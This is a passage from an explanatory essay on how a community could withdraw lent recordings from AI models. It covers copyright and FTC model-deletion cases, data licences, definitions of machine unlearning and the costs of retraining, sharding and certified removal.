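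The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, accepted that Stability had not trained the model in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model, which Stability had brought into the country, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) accepted expert evidence that the weights could not store all the training images. The dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. In a passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) reproduces, she held that the weights are not an infringing copy and do not store one, describing them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

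The model is too small to hold every training image, but it may hold a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. The gap between the size of the model and the size of its training data is much smaller for text. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Apertus takes up about 140 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at perhaps four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, which is only about 430 times more.

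Getty argued that exposing the model to its photographs during training was enough to make the model a copy. It never claimed that the weights contained any of the photographs, and Smith noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorised one. The judgment therefore rejects the idea that influence alone makes a model a copy, which weakens the position of a community that wants copyright to cover everything its recordings changed. It does not settle how an English court would treat a work that a model can recite. Getty has since asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

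In its claim against OpenAI in Munich, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had evidence that OpenAI's models reproduced song lyrics without deceptive prompting (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Regional Court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters and that it did not need to establish in detail how memorisation works. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it also made no difference to the court that the model holds the words as probability values. The court accepted that an EU exception for text and data mining covers copies made to assemble a training set, but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

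The legal scholar Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that this treats a by-product of training as copying and undermines the text and data mining exception. The objection has some force, since most large models have probably memorised something, and a strict reading would make nearly all of them infringing. But the exception exists to let people extract patterns from works, and a model that reproduces a whole verse has kept more than a pattern.

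The two rulings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because GEMA could show that the model recited its material and Getty did not try to show this. For the lent recordings, the Munich court's reasoning would help only if someone could get the model to recite a transcript. According to the technical evidence agreed in the London case, the presumed main cause of memorisation is duplicated training data, in combination with outliers, which are patterns that a network cannot easily represent together with the rest. Transcripts in a language with few other texts, which a developer reuses in several stages of training, could fit this description well.

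The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model, and suggests that OpenAI might comply by filtering outputs, obtaining licences or retraining future versions. A filter could stop the model from printing the lyrics but would leave them in the weights, so by the court's reasoning the storage would continue. Moving the servers to another country might also satisfy the storage part of the order.

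The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, in a case about six well-known songs. Suno may not copy them or train its model on them without permission, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. Rath (2026) writes in *Klage der Gema* that Suno has to pay damages, but the laut.de report describes that point as not finally decided. Neither Munich judgment was final on that date, and OpenAI's appeal was still pending. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports on a separate case, in which an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright in news articles. The adviser's view concerns what a model produces and does not settle what its weights contain.

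Even if courts fully accepted GEMA's argument, that might not help the lending community, because copyright in old recordings often belongs to the linguist who made them or the institution that paid for the work. Traditional stories may have no identifiable author, or be so old that any copyright has expired. An archive that holds the rights could sue on the community's behalf, if it was willing.

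### Orders to delete models

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than European authorities by repeatedly making companies destroy models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after court orders to give up illegally obtained money. The practice began in 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

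The best-known case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company settled in January 2021. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, lists what it had to delete:

- photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- face embeddings, the numerical descriptions of faces, that it had computed without the users' express consent
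- any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The order covered the original files, an intermediate form of the data and the finished model, much as a community would want an order to cover its sound files, audio tokens and weights. According to Weil, a law firm, the order also required Everalbum to get affirmative consent for any future use of biometric information, including training new models. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that a commissioner pointed out at the time that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms that drew much of their value from ill-gotten data, and that he called the change "an important course correction".

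*America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) gives Kurbo, a children's privacy case from March 2022, as its next example. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has republished an account of later cases. Amazon's Ring, which sells security cameras, had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and an education technology company had to delete any models it had developed with pupils' data. In another settlement, Amazon had to delete children's voice recordings.

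Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in written statements to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. This gives a company a strong reason not to lie, but it gives outsiders no way to check the model. An honest statement could also be wrong if the company had lost track of a copy. A regulator that can demand documents and punish false statements can rely on this procedure more comfortably than a community that can do neither.

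Deleting the whole model avoids any argument about what one photo contributed to it. The FTC can easily order this for a specialised product built on the disputed data, but none of these cases concerned a general-purpose language model. The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum share, so read literally, 5 million disputed tokens out of 15 trillion would be enough. In practice, the FTC would have to defend the order as proportionate. According to Mintz, FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter traced the power to order algorithms deleted to the agency's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". A court might well find that destroying an entire model over so small a share of its data does not meet that standard.

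The lending community could complain to the FTC but could not make it act. Its complaint would be strongest if the developer had broken a promise to the archive, for example to use the recordings only for a dictionary. A developer that took the transcripts from the web without promising anything would be harder to accuse of deception.

### What licences can add

A licence can create rights that no statute provides, because the parties can agree on almost anything, including what happens to a model when permission ends. But the most common open-data licences make permission permanent.

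Creative Commons publishes standard licences that authors can attach to their work. These licences cannot be revoked for people who already have the material and follow the terms. An archive that put the transcripts online under such a licence can take them down or offer new visitors different terms, but a developer that has already downloaded them may keep using and sharing them. The community's change of mind does not end that permission, so there is no withdrawal to apply to a trained model. CC0, the most permissive Creative Commons tool, gives up as many rights as the law allows. Chijioke Okorie, one of the two lawyers who designed an alternative licence for African data, says that funders of African datasets typically require CC0 (Tarkowski 2026, in *noodl*). A community that accepts such a grant may have given up its ability to withdraw consent before any developer obtains the data.

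A developer that breaks the licence's terms, for instance by leaving out the required attribution, loses its permission, though under the current version it regains it by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it. The archive may also have had no right to license the material, since a licence covers only the rights the licensor holds. In either case copyright law governs the dispute, and what happens to the model depends on whether a court follows the London or the Munich court.

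Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, wrote its Kaitiakitanga licence to avoid open licensing of this kind. The broadcaster argues that by simply open-sourcing its data it would allow itself to be "colonised digitally". Tarkowski says the licence establishes guardianship of data and returns benefits to the communities the data came from. It also covers models derived from the data, so the broadcaster can argue that a company whose permission ends has to stop using the model as well as the recordings. The licence comes closer to the fourth demand than anything in the GDPR.

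The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which Okorie designed with Melissa Omino for African language data, sets different terms depending on where the user is. It builds on Creative Commons terms, including attribution and a duty to share adaptations on the same terms. Users in Africa and in any other country that the World Bank does not class as high-income get roughly the usual open terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies, which could be money, computing infrastructure or training for local researchers. The licence has no general ban on commercial use.

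The community has the most bargaining power before training, because the benefit is due before anyone uses the data. What it could still demand afterwards is uncertain. If NOODL follows Creative Commons on revocation as it does on attribution, a company that has provided the agreed benefit may keep both the dataset and the model, even if the community later withdraws consent. A company that never gave the benefit has no permission to use the data, and the data provider could pursue it for breach. Whether the duty to share adaptations covers a trained model again depends largely on whether the model counts as an adaptation of the data.

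So far there are few practical examples to learn from. Tarkowski calls NOODL an experiment with one licence and one dataset, a speech corpus for Dholuo, a Kenyan language with 5 million speakers. People who helped create the corpus chose the licence in workshops. The licence's designers also promote a "split sheet" that records who contributed to a dataset and in what proportion. This partial provenance record could help if a contributor later withdraws. But Tarkowski doubts whether communities can enforce benefit sharing, which requires monitoring how others use the data.

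Enforcement against a trained model would be harder still. Contract law binds a developer that signed an agreement or accepted a licence, and the agreement can require it to retire the model, whatever the weights contain. A developer that copied the recordings from another website accepted no terms, so the community can rely only on copyright, if it owns any. In the invented case, the community made its agreement with the archive, and the archive made a separate one with the developer. Unless the archive passed on the community's terms, the developer may owe the community nothing under either agreement.

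## Four meanings of removing data from a model

Even a developer that agrees to remove the 300 hours of recordings still has to know what to remove. An agreement or court order that says only "remove the data" could refer to any of these:

- the stored files: the sound, the transcripts, and all tokenised or reposted copies
- their influence on the weights: whatever is different about the model because it trained on them
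- the knowledge they carried: what the model can do with the community's stories, names and language, wherever it learned this
- outputs that resemble them: text close to a transcript, or speech that sounds like one of the speakers.

A developer can remove one of these and leave the others in place. Deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) add in *Descent-to-Delete* that it may not protect future models either, if developers build those from earlier ones. The Apertus team built version 1.5 this way. An output filter stops users from seeing the transcripts but leaves the files and the weights unchanged.

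Researchers use the word "unlearning" for nearly all of these meanings, and those who want a stricter definition disagree about what it should be. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls that "untraining" and keeps "unlearning" for removing everything a model has learned about a concept or behaviour. A developer that announces it has "unlearned" the recordings might therefore mean that it has removed their influence, that it has removed the knowledge in them, or only that the model now refuses to recite them. Here, "machine unlearning" means removing the influence of a specified set of data.

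### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues sort the methods into two groups. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights, while suppression keeps chosen content out of the model's output. Suppression includes extra training that steers a model away from a subject, and filters that check its output before a user sees it. No suppression method guarantees that the weights no longer encode the content, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning.

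They list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does, and all five could arise with the lent recordings. Suppression is no substitute for removal, since information that a model never reveals can still affect its answers. A model can also produce a phone number it never trained on, because it has learned what phone numbers look like, so removal does not guarantee suppression. Users can also supply what is missing. If someone pastes half of a story into a prompt, a model that never trained on the story may complete it from similar ones. Controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them, so an innocent sentence in the community's language could end up in a forged letter from its council. Finally, removal and suppression can both have unintended effects. Training a model to avoid a story about a river might make it worse at answering ordinary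 questions about the river.

Sometimes suppression is all the law requires. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to keep certain links out of the results for a person's name on its European search pages, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. That dispute was about what other people could see, whereas the lending community may object to the use itself. Bogen and colleagues note that suppression might not be a relevant remedy when the main problem is a lack of consent. Suppression can also get in the way of deletion, because a filter has to recognise a story to block it, so the developer may need to keep a copy.

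### The retrained reference model

To tell whether the recordings still influence the model, one compares it with the retrained reference model. To make the reference model, the developer discards the old weights and repeats the same training procedure on the retain set alone, so the recordings cannot have influenced the result. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so most methods only try to approximate the reference model.

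Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Retraining without the withdrawn data could therefore produce many possible models, some more likely than others. Exact unlearning must produce each of them with the same probability as retraining would, and Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a limited set of prompts does not establish this. A single set of weights is also not enough to determine whether a developer has met the definition.

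A model can meet this standard and still know a lot about the recordings, because it only has to lose the knowledge they added. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an item right if it trained on the item, minus the probability if it did not. Suppose 70 out of 100 models trained with the recordings correctly complete a proverb from the transcripts, compared with 60 out of 100 trained without them. The recordings account for ten percentage points. A retrained model will still complete the proverb 60% of the time, so a method that reduced this to zero would miss the target, as would one that left it at 70%. If the recordings made no difference to this or anything else, perfect unlearning would require no change to the model.

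Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much deleted text a retrained model can still reproduce. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it completed word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Every one of these still-completed passages that they looked up had a near-duplicate in the training data.

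A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, cut the rate to about 1%. Most of the remaining 1% was predictable material such as counting in Roman numerals, but the filter also deleted 31% of the training data. The 40% figure probably overstates the risk for the transcripts, because Liu and colleagues started with passages that the first model had already memorised, many of them standard phrases from websites.

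Image models can do something similar. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's photographs from places like Disney World.

### The (ε, δ) definition

A developer that only approximates retraining has to state how close it gets. Neel and colleagues did this in 2020 with a definition that builds on earlier work by Ginart and colleagues. The idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues give, a method $\mathcal{U}$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if the following holds for every training set $D$, every forget set $S$ within it, and every set $R$ of possible models:

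$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, so $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the original model and $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ is the reference, trained on the retain set. The method $\mathcal{U}$ takes the original model, the forget set and the full data, and returns an altered model. $R$ is the set of all models with a given outcome, such as completing the proverb correctly. $\Pr$ is the probability, over the randomness in training and unlearning, that the resulting model is in $R$. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

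If ε = 0.1, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% likelier than under retraining, plus δ, because $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105. Retrained models complete the proverb with a probability of 60%, so the unlearned model may do so with a probability of at most 66.3%, plus δ. The original model, at 70%, would fail unless δ were fairly large. The other inequality limits how far the method can lower the probability, which must be at least about 54.3% when δ is zero.

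For rare outcomes, δ matters far more than ε. Suppose only one in a million retrained models would recite a secret song, and δ is 0.001. The definition then allows the unlearned model to recite it with a probability of about one in a thousand, a thousand times the probability for a retrained model. The community should ask for a δ well below the probability of any outcome it fears.

It should also check that the guarantee covers the whole forget set. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, defines exact unlearning for the deletion of one item. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy already has such a guarantee for each record, but that the guarantee weakens when many records are deleted together. In the simplest case, ε for one record becomes kε for k records. The transcripts fill about 1,200 training sequences,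 so an ε of 0.1 for each would become 120 for all of them. The guarantee would then be worthless, because $e^{120}$ is a number with 53 digits.

Neel and colleagues also distinguish between methods where everything the developer saves meets the definition and methods where only the published model does. In the second kind, the developer keeps a secret version to work from when the next request arrives. The difference matters to anyone who distrusts the developer, and a community that wants to stop further use needs the first, stricter kind. Neel and colleagues also cite evidence that someone who can compare a model before and after a deletion may learn more about the deleted data. This is a problem if the data is a secret song and people still have the old model on their computers.

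Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, object that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about behaviour. They flipped the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall, and accuracy fell by 12% to 82%. This is a good reason not to measure unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights, but it does not undermine the (ε, δ) definition. That definition's guarantee holds for every set of models $R$, including the set of all models that recite a certain song, so it also covers outputs.

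They argue more convincingly that this guarantee is only relative to the reference. If retrained models reproduce the song, an unlearned one may do so too. In another of their tests, an image classifier labelled 84% of certain pictures correctly when trained on them and only 33% when retrained without them, but its set of plausible labels included the right one almost as often after retraining.

### Trying the definitions on the lent recordings

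Suppose the developer retrains without the recordings. The files and their influence are gone, but the new model can still speak the community's language, which it learned from missionary texts and a few websites. Yoon and colleagues would consider this correct, since a model should be able to use what the retain set contains. To remove this knowledge as well, Triantafillou and colleagues would take a model trained without any example of it as the reference.

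Removing a language in this sense means deleting everything written or spoken in it, including the recordings of a neighbouring community that is happy with the model. The developer would also have to decide what to do about grammars written in English, place names on maps, and texts in closely related languages. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition may not work for very general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, because no particular part of the data produces them. The data behind a language is easier to identify, but still difficult.

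Conversely, if the recordings were most of what the model had in the language, retraining would remove most of its fluency. Yoon and colleagues insist that this counts as success, however unwelcome to the developer, because an ability that came from the forget set should go with it. In their view, a method designed to preserve that ability is not unlearning. What the community gets from retraining therefore depends on how much other people have published in its language.

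Restricted stories raise a different problem, because a model can also learn them from other sources. Suppose the transcripts include a story that only certain families may tell, and a visitor who heard it has retold it in English on a travel blog. A model retrained without the transcript can still tell the story if it trained on the blog. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of overlap that uses invented professors. Each of five documents describes the same 60 professors in its own style, plus 12 who appear in no other document. A method that removes one document should erase its wording and its 12 unique professors, but it loses marks if the model forgets the 60 shared ones.

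This scoring makes sense for their example, an earthquake that both a newspaper and Wikipedia describe. For the community's story, it would count survival as a success and penalise a method that removed the story as the community wanted. The developer could add the blog to the forget set, but would have to find it first. Even the strict filter that removed almost a third of Liu and colleagues' data matches sequences of tokens, so it would miss an English retelling of a story told in another language.

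Now suppose that instead of retraining, the developer trains the existing model to decline requests for the story. The model no longer recites the story, though its weights still encode it. Alkhatib and colleagues would accept a version of this. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a certificate that it will not reveal private information about them to one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such information.

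The certificate they propose sets two minimum probabilities. On ordinary prompts, the output must be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α. On prompts about the forgotten material, the model must withhold that material with probability at least β. If β is 0.99, one such prompt in a hundred may still bring out the story, so 10,000 attempts could produce it 100 times. The certificate also relies on users' prompts resembling those in the test. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail when someone deliberately probes for the forgotten material, though they think statistical methods can help.

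For a secret song, the certified model may still be the better choice. A community that mainly fears exposure gains little from a model that never trained on its recordings if that model performs the song anyway. But if the community objects to a company profiting from its elders' voices, preventing the model from repeating one story does little to address that objection, because the model still uses what it learned from the tapes for everything else it produces in the language. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about a model trained without permission on another model's solutions to mathematical problems. It could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves accept that guarantees about outputs may not satisfy laws that forbid the use of the data.

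### Why removing the files may not satisfy the community

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. Retraining without the files removes their influence from the model.
2. The community's claim concerns its knowledge and language as well as the files.
3. A model can learn the same knowledge and language from other sources.
4. So a developer can remove the files and their influence perfectly and still leave part of the claim unmet.

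The first premise is true by construction if the forget set is complete and the new training data contains nothing that the old model generated from the recordings. The experiments with retrained models support the third premise. Most of the disagreement is about the second. The frameworks for Indigenous data count stories, songs and languages as data, and *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a definition of Indigenous data sovereignty that covers "cultural knowledge". But the definition concerns data "collected from our communities", which fits the tapes better than the travel blog. A right to control the records of a story does not obviously include a right to control the story wherever it appears.

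Engineers are at least familiar with a target this broad. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental attempt to stop a model from producing Harry Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the books, blog posts or news articles.

Critics will say that nobody can claim a whole language, and they seem to be right. Other communities and people who have moved away also speak it, and learners and linguists write in it. A right to remove the language from a model would let one community veto the use of other communities' recordings, which none of the frameworks allows. But the objection does not apply to the restricted story, which belongs to particular families and which most speakers of the language may never have heard. If the community objects to a machine that imitates its members, it does not need to claim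 the language to do so.

The developer might also reply that consent covers only what people gave. The community lent tapes, so it can take back tapes, and retraining without them completes the withdrawal. This is hard to fault as an account of withdrawal, but it does not settle what should happen to the blogger's version, for which nobody asked the community's consent. Because the community never consented to that use, its objection is a refusal rather than a withdrawal. After retraining, the developer could truthfully say that it had honoured the withdrawal, but not that the community had everything it wanted.

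Another objection is that whether a model may keep knowledge from other sources depends on those sources' consent. On this view, the model may keep what it learned from the neighbouring community's recordings, because that community agreed to their use. Bogen and colleagues similarly say that a person whose privacy complaint is a lack of consent may not object to inferences about them drawn entirely from data processed with proper consent.

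Developers may like this objection, but it also helps the community. The missionary who printed a ceremony may never have had the community's consent, and the blogger did not have it. If every source needs consent, the community can turn its claim to the knowledge into a request to remove those files too. This is probably the most workable form of the claim, since a developer can at least search for files. It fails if nobody can find the source, or if the model pieces the story together from fragments that are harmless on their own. The argument therefore holds for restricted knowledge that outsiders have published, but it is weak for the language as a whole.

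### Which kind of removal each demand needs

The five demands that a community can base on the frameworks call for different kinds of removal.

| Demand | Stored files | Influence on the weights | Knowledge | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop further use | Essential | Essential if running a trained model counts as use | More than the demand requires | Not enough, because the use continues |
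| Return or delete copies | Meets the demand, once the community has its own copy | Needed only if the weights count as a copy | More than the demand requires | Not enough |
| Remove the influence from models | Necessary, but not enough | Meets the demand | More than the demand requires | Not enough |
| Control derived models | No effect on existing models | Takes the recordings out of the model, but gives the community no say over it | Can stop a model from telling a story or speaking the language | Can stop a model from imitating a voice while the safeguard lasts |
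| Receive evidence | A list of copies and deletions | A comparison with the retrained reference model | Tests of what the model can still do | Tests of what the model produces |

Control of derived models doesn't fit this table well, because a community that wants a say over a model is not asking for anything to be removed from it. Removal can weaken the community's position. If the lent recordings made up most of the training data for a speech model, the community has a good argument for owning at least part of that model. Once the developer retrains without them, the community loses that argument, and the developer has a somewhat worse model that no one else has a claim to. The community may therefore do better to negotiate over control first and ask for removal only if that fails.

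## Removal by retraining, and its cost

If the community asks for removal, the only certain way to provide it is to retrain the model without the recordings. Most research on guaranteed removal is about getting the same result without repeating the whole training run.

### What a full retraining costs

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a training run at six operations per weight per token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which makes two operations, and working out the gradients takes about four more. For 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

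$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Developers train models on GPUs, chips that can each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a well-run job. The run would take 4.4 million hours, or about 500 years, on a single GPU, and six and a half weeks on 4,000 of them. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost nearly $9 million, excluding failed attempts, fine-tuning and tests.

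By the same rule, training on the transcripts took about an hour and a half of the original run on one GPU. Including the audio tokens would bring that to 14 hours. To undo this training, the developer has to repeat the rest of the run. The computation needed hardly depends on how much data the developer removes, so removing a single sentence takes about as much as removing all 300 hours. A large company could do this occasionally, but Bogen and colleagues point out that many thousands of people might make such requests, each requiring its own run.

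Working out the new weights from only the old ones and the withdrawn recordings would take far less compute than retraining. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that this is impossible for some learning methods, because different datasets can produce the same model yet require different models after the same deletion. Suppose that "training" means storing only the largest number in the data. The datasets {9, 7} and {9, 3} both produce a 9. If someone withdraws the 9, the first should give 7 and the second 3, but nobody can tell which from the stored 9. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model without its training data is in this position. Exact methods that need less compute than full retraining therefore keep extra records from the start, such as additional checkpoints or a log of the run.

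### Splitting the data into shards

The best-known of these methods is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Split the training data into shards, with each item in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no gradients or weights pass between the models.
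3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, first slice 1, then slices 1 and 2, and so on. Save a checkpoint before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, put it to all the models and combine their answers, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
5. When someone withdraws an item, find its shard and slice, return to the checkpoint saved before that slice, and train that one model again from there without the item.

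With 20 shards, one request costs at most a twentieth of a full run, or about 220,000 GPU-hours instead of 4.4 million. Slicing saves up to another third on average. If *K* requests arrive together and fall at random among *S* shards, the expected share of the training to repeat is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

If 20 requests fall at random across 20 shards, about 13 shards (64%) are expected to need retraining. With 60 requests the expected share is 95%, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the advantage of sharding disappears at around three requests per shard.

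These figures assume that each request covers a single item, but the lent transcripts fill about 1,200 training sequences. A random split would almost certainly put some of them in every shard, so this one withdrawal would take as much compute as retraining everything. If the developer had kept them together in one shard, it would take a twentieth of that compute, and if it had also put them in the last of 50 slices, it would take 1/510, or about 8,600 GPU-hours.

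To do that, the developer has to guess who might withdraw. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this with three imaginary countries, one of which held a tenth of the data and whose people were five to ten times as likely to ask for deletion. Grouping the data by likelihood of withdrawal reduced the expected retraining and lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that people disadvantaged by a model may be more likely to withdraw, and that grouping their data could make its predictions less fair. Grouping is a serious problem for a small language, because if all its text sits in one shard, only one of the 20 models learns the language and the other 19 outvote that model. The developer could send questions in that language only to that model, but the model would then be in effect a detachable module.

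SISA loses more accuracy on harder tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.5 times as fast, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 requests only 1.4 times as fast. The models' top five guesses also included the right category 19 percentage points less often, because each model had seen too few examples of each category. The loss shrank to under one point when they started from a model already trained on ImageNet and split a second, smaller dataset into ten shards, but this speeds up removal only from the second dataset.

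Researchers are still working on SISA for image classifiers, for example in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), but it is much less suited to large language models. Training twenty models with 70 billion weights each would take no more computation than training one, because each would see only a twentieth of the data, but every answer would take 20 times the computation and the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. Smaller models would take less computation to run but would be less capable. The method also assumes that each item is in only one shard, but the web is full of copies, which could end up in different shards. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, describe such exact methods and full retraining as prohibitively expensive for language models.

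### Certified removal

Another approach is to correct the existing weights and prove that the result is close enough to retraining under the (ε, δ) definition. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, did this for simple models such as logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes by adding up their weighted features. The loss of such a model is convex: plotted against the weights, it has the shape of a bowl. With a small penalty on large weights, the bowl has a single lowest point, and training finds it. Removing an item changes the bowl slightly and moves that point. The method estimates the new position in one step:

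$$w^{-} = w^{*} + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $w^{*}$ is the trained weights, and $\Delta$ is the removed item's gradient, including its share of the penalty. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves in each direction. The gradient measures how strongly the item influenced the weights, and the curvature determines how far the weights should move to compensate.

In least-squares regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, the step lands on the new minimum and the removal is exact. In other models it misses slightly, and the direction of the miss could reveal something about the removed item. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide errors up to a fixed total. The errors add up with each removal, and when they reach that total the developer has to retrain. Removing many items in a single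 step is faster, but the worst-case error then grows with the square of their number, so it is 1.4 million times larger for 1,200 items than for one.

In a test on a million photographs of scenes, removing one photograph took half a second, while retraining took two minutes. Configuring the method to support more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The method removed data only from the system's last layer. That layer used features extracted from the photographs by a large network trained on a billion Instagram images. The method did not change that network because its training data was public, a reason the lending community would be unlikely to accept.

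In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) asked how many items a developer can remove before the model gets noticeably worse on new data. For convex losses, the number is at least on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training items and $d$ the number of weights. They also show that differential privacy generally guarantees only $n/d^{1/2}$. With a million items and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 100,000 and 10,000 removals.

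The proofs rest on conditions that a deep network does not meet.

| Condition | Simple convex model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has a single lowest point | True, with a penalty on large weights | False; training can end in many different places |
| Training reaches that point | Very nearly | Developers usually stop earlier |
| Known limits on gradients and on how fast the curvature changes | Easy to prove | No useful limits for the whole network |
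| The curvature matrix is small enough to invert | True for thousands of weights | Out of reach for billions |

For a model with 70 billion weights, the curvature matrix would have 4.9 × 10²¹ entries. The number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights, so inverting it would take about 3.4 × 10³² operations, roughly 50 million times as many as retraining the model.

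Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) extends certified unlearning to non-convex functions, which deep networks have. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers models with about as many weights as training items. It finds that making the model 100 times larger cuts the error of one correction step by a factor of ten and the error of two steps by a factor of 1,000. Its experiments again use logistic regression. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all such methods for models that classify or predict, and that they do not carry over directly to generative models.

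Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, propose loosening the definition of unlearning. The usual definition protects against an attacker who knows all the remaining data. They consider this unrealistic and ask for protection only against someone who obtains what the system has stored. This makes exact removal more efficient for linear classifiers. The looser definition suits people who fear exposure of their data better than a community that objects to its data being used at all.

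Even where certified removal works, unusual items are the hardest to remove. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped handwritten digits needed larger corrections than typical ones. Transcripts in a language with few other texts would probably count as unusual too.

### Replaying a logged training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that keeps the ordinary way of training and records enough to repeat it exactly. For every small batch, a log stores the item identifiers, the random seed and the step size. When someone withdraws data, the developer deletes it from the training files, returns to the last checkpoint before any of it was used, and reruns the same steps. The program replaces each deleted item with a dummy that contributes nothing to the loss.

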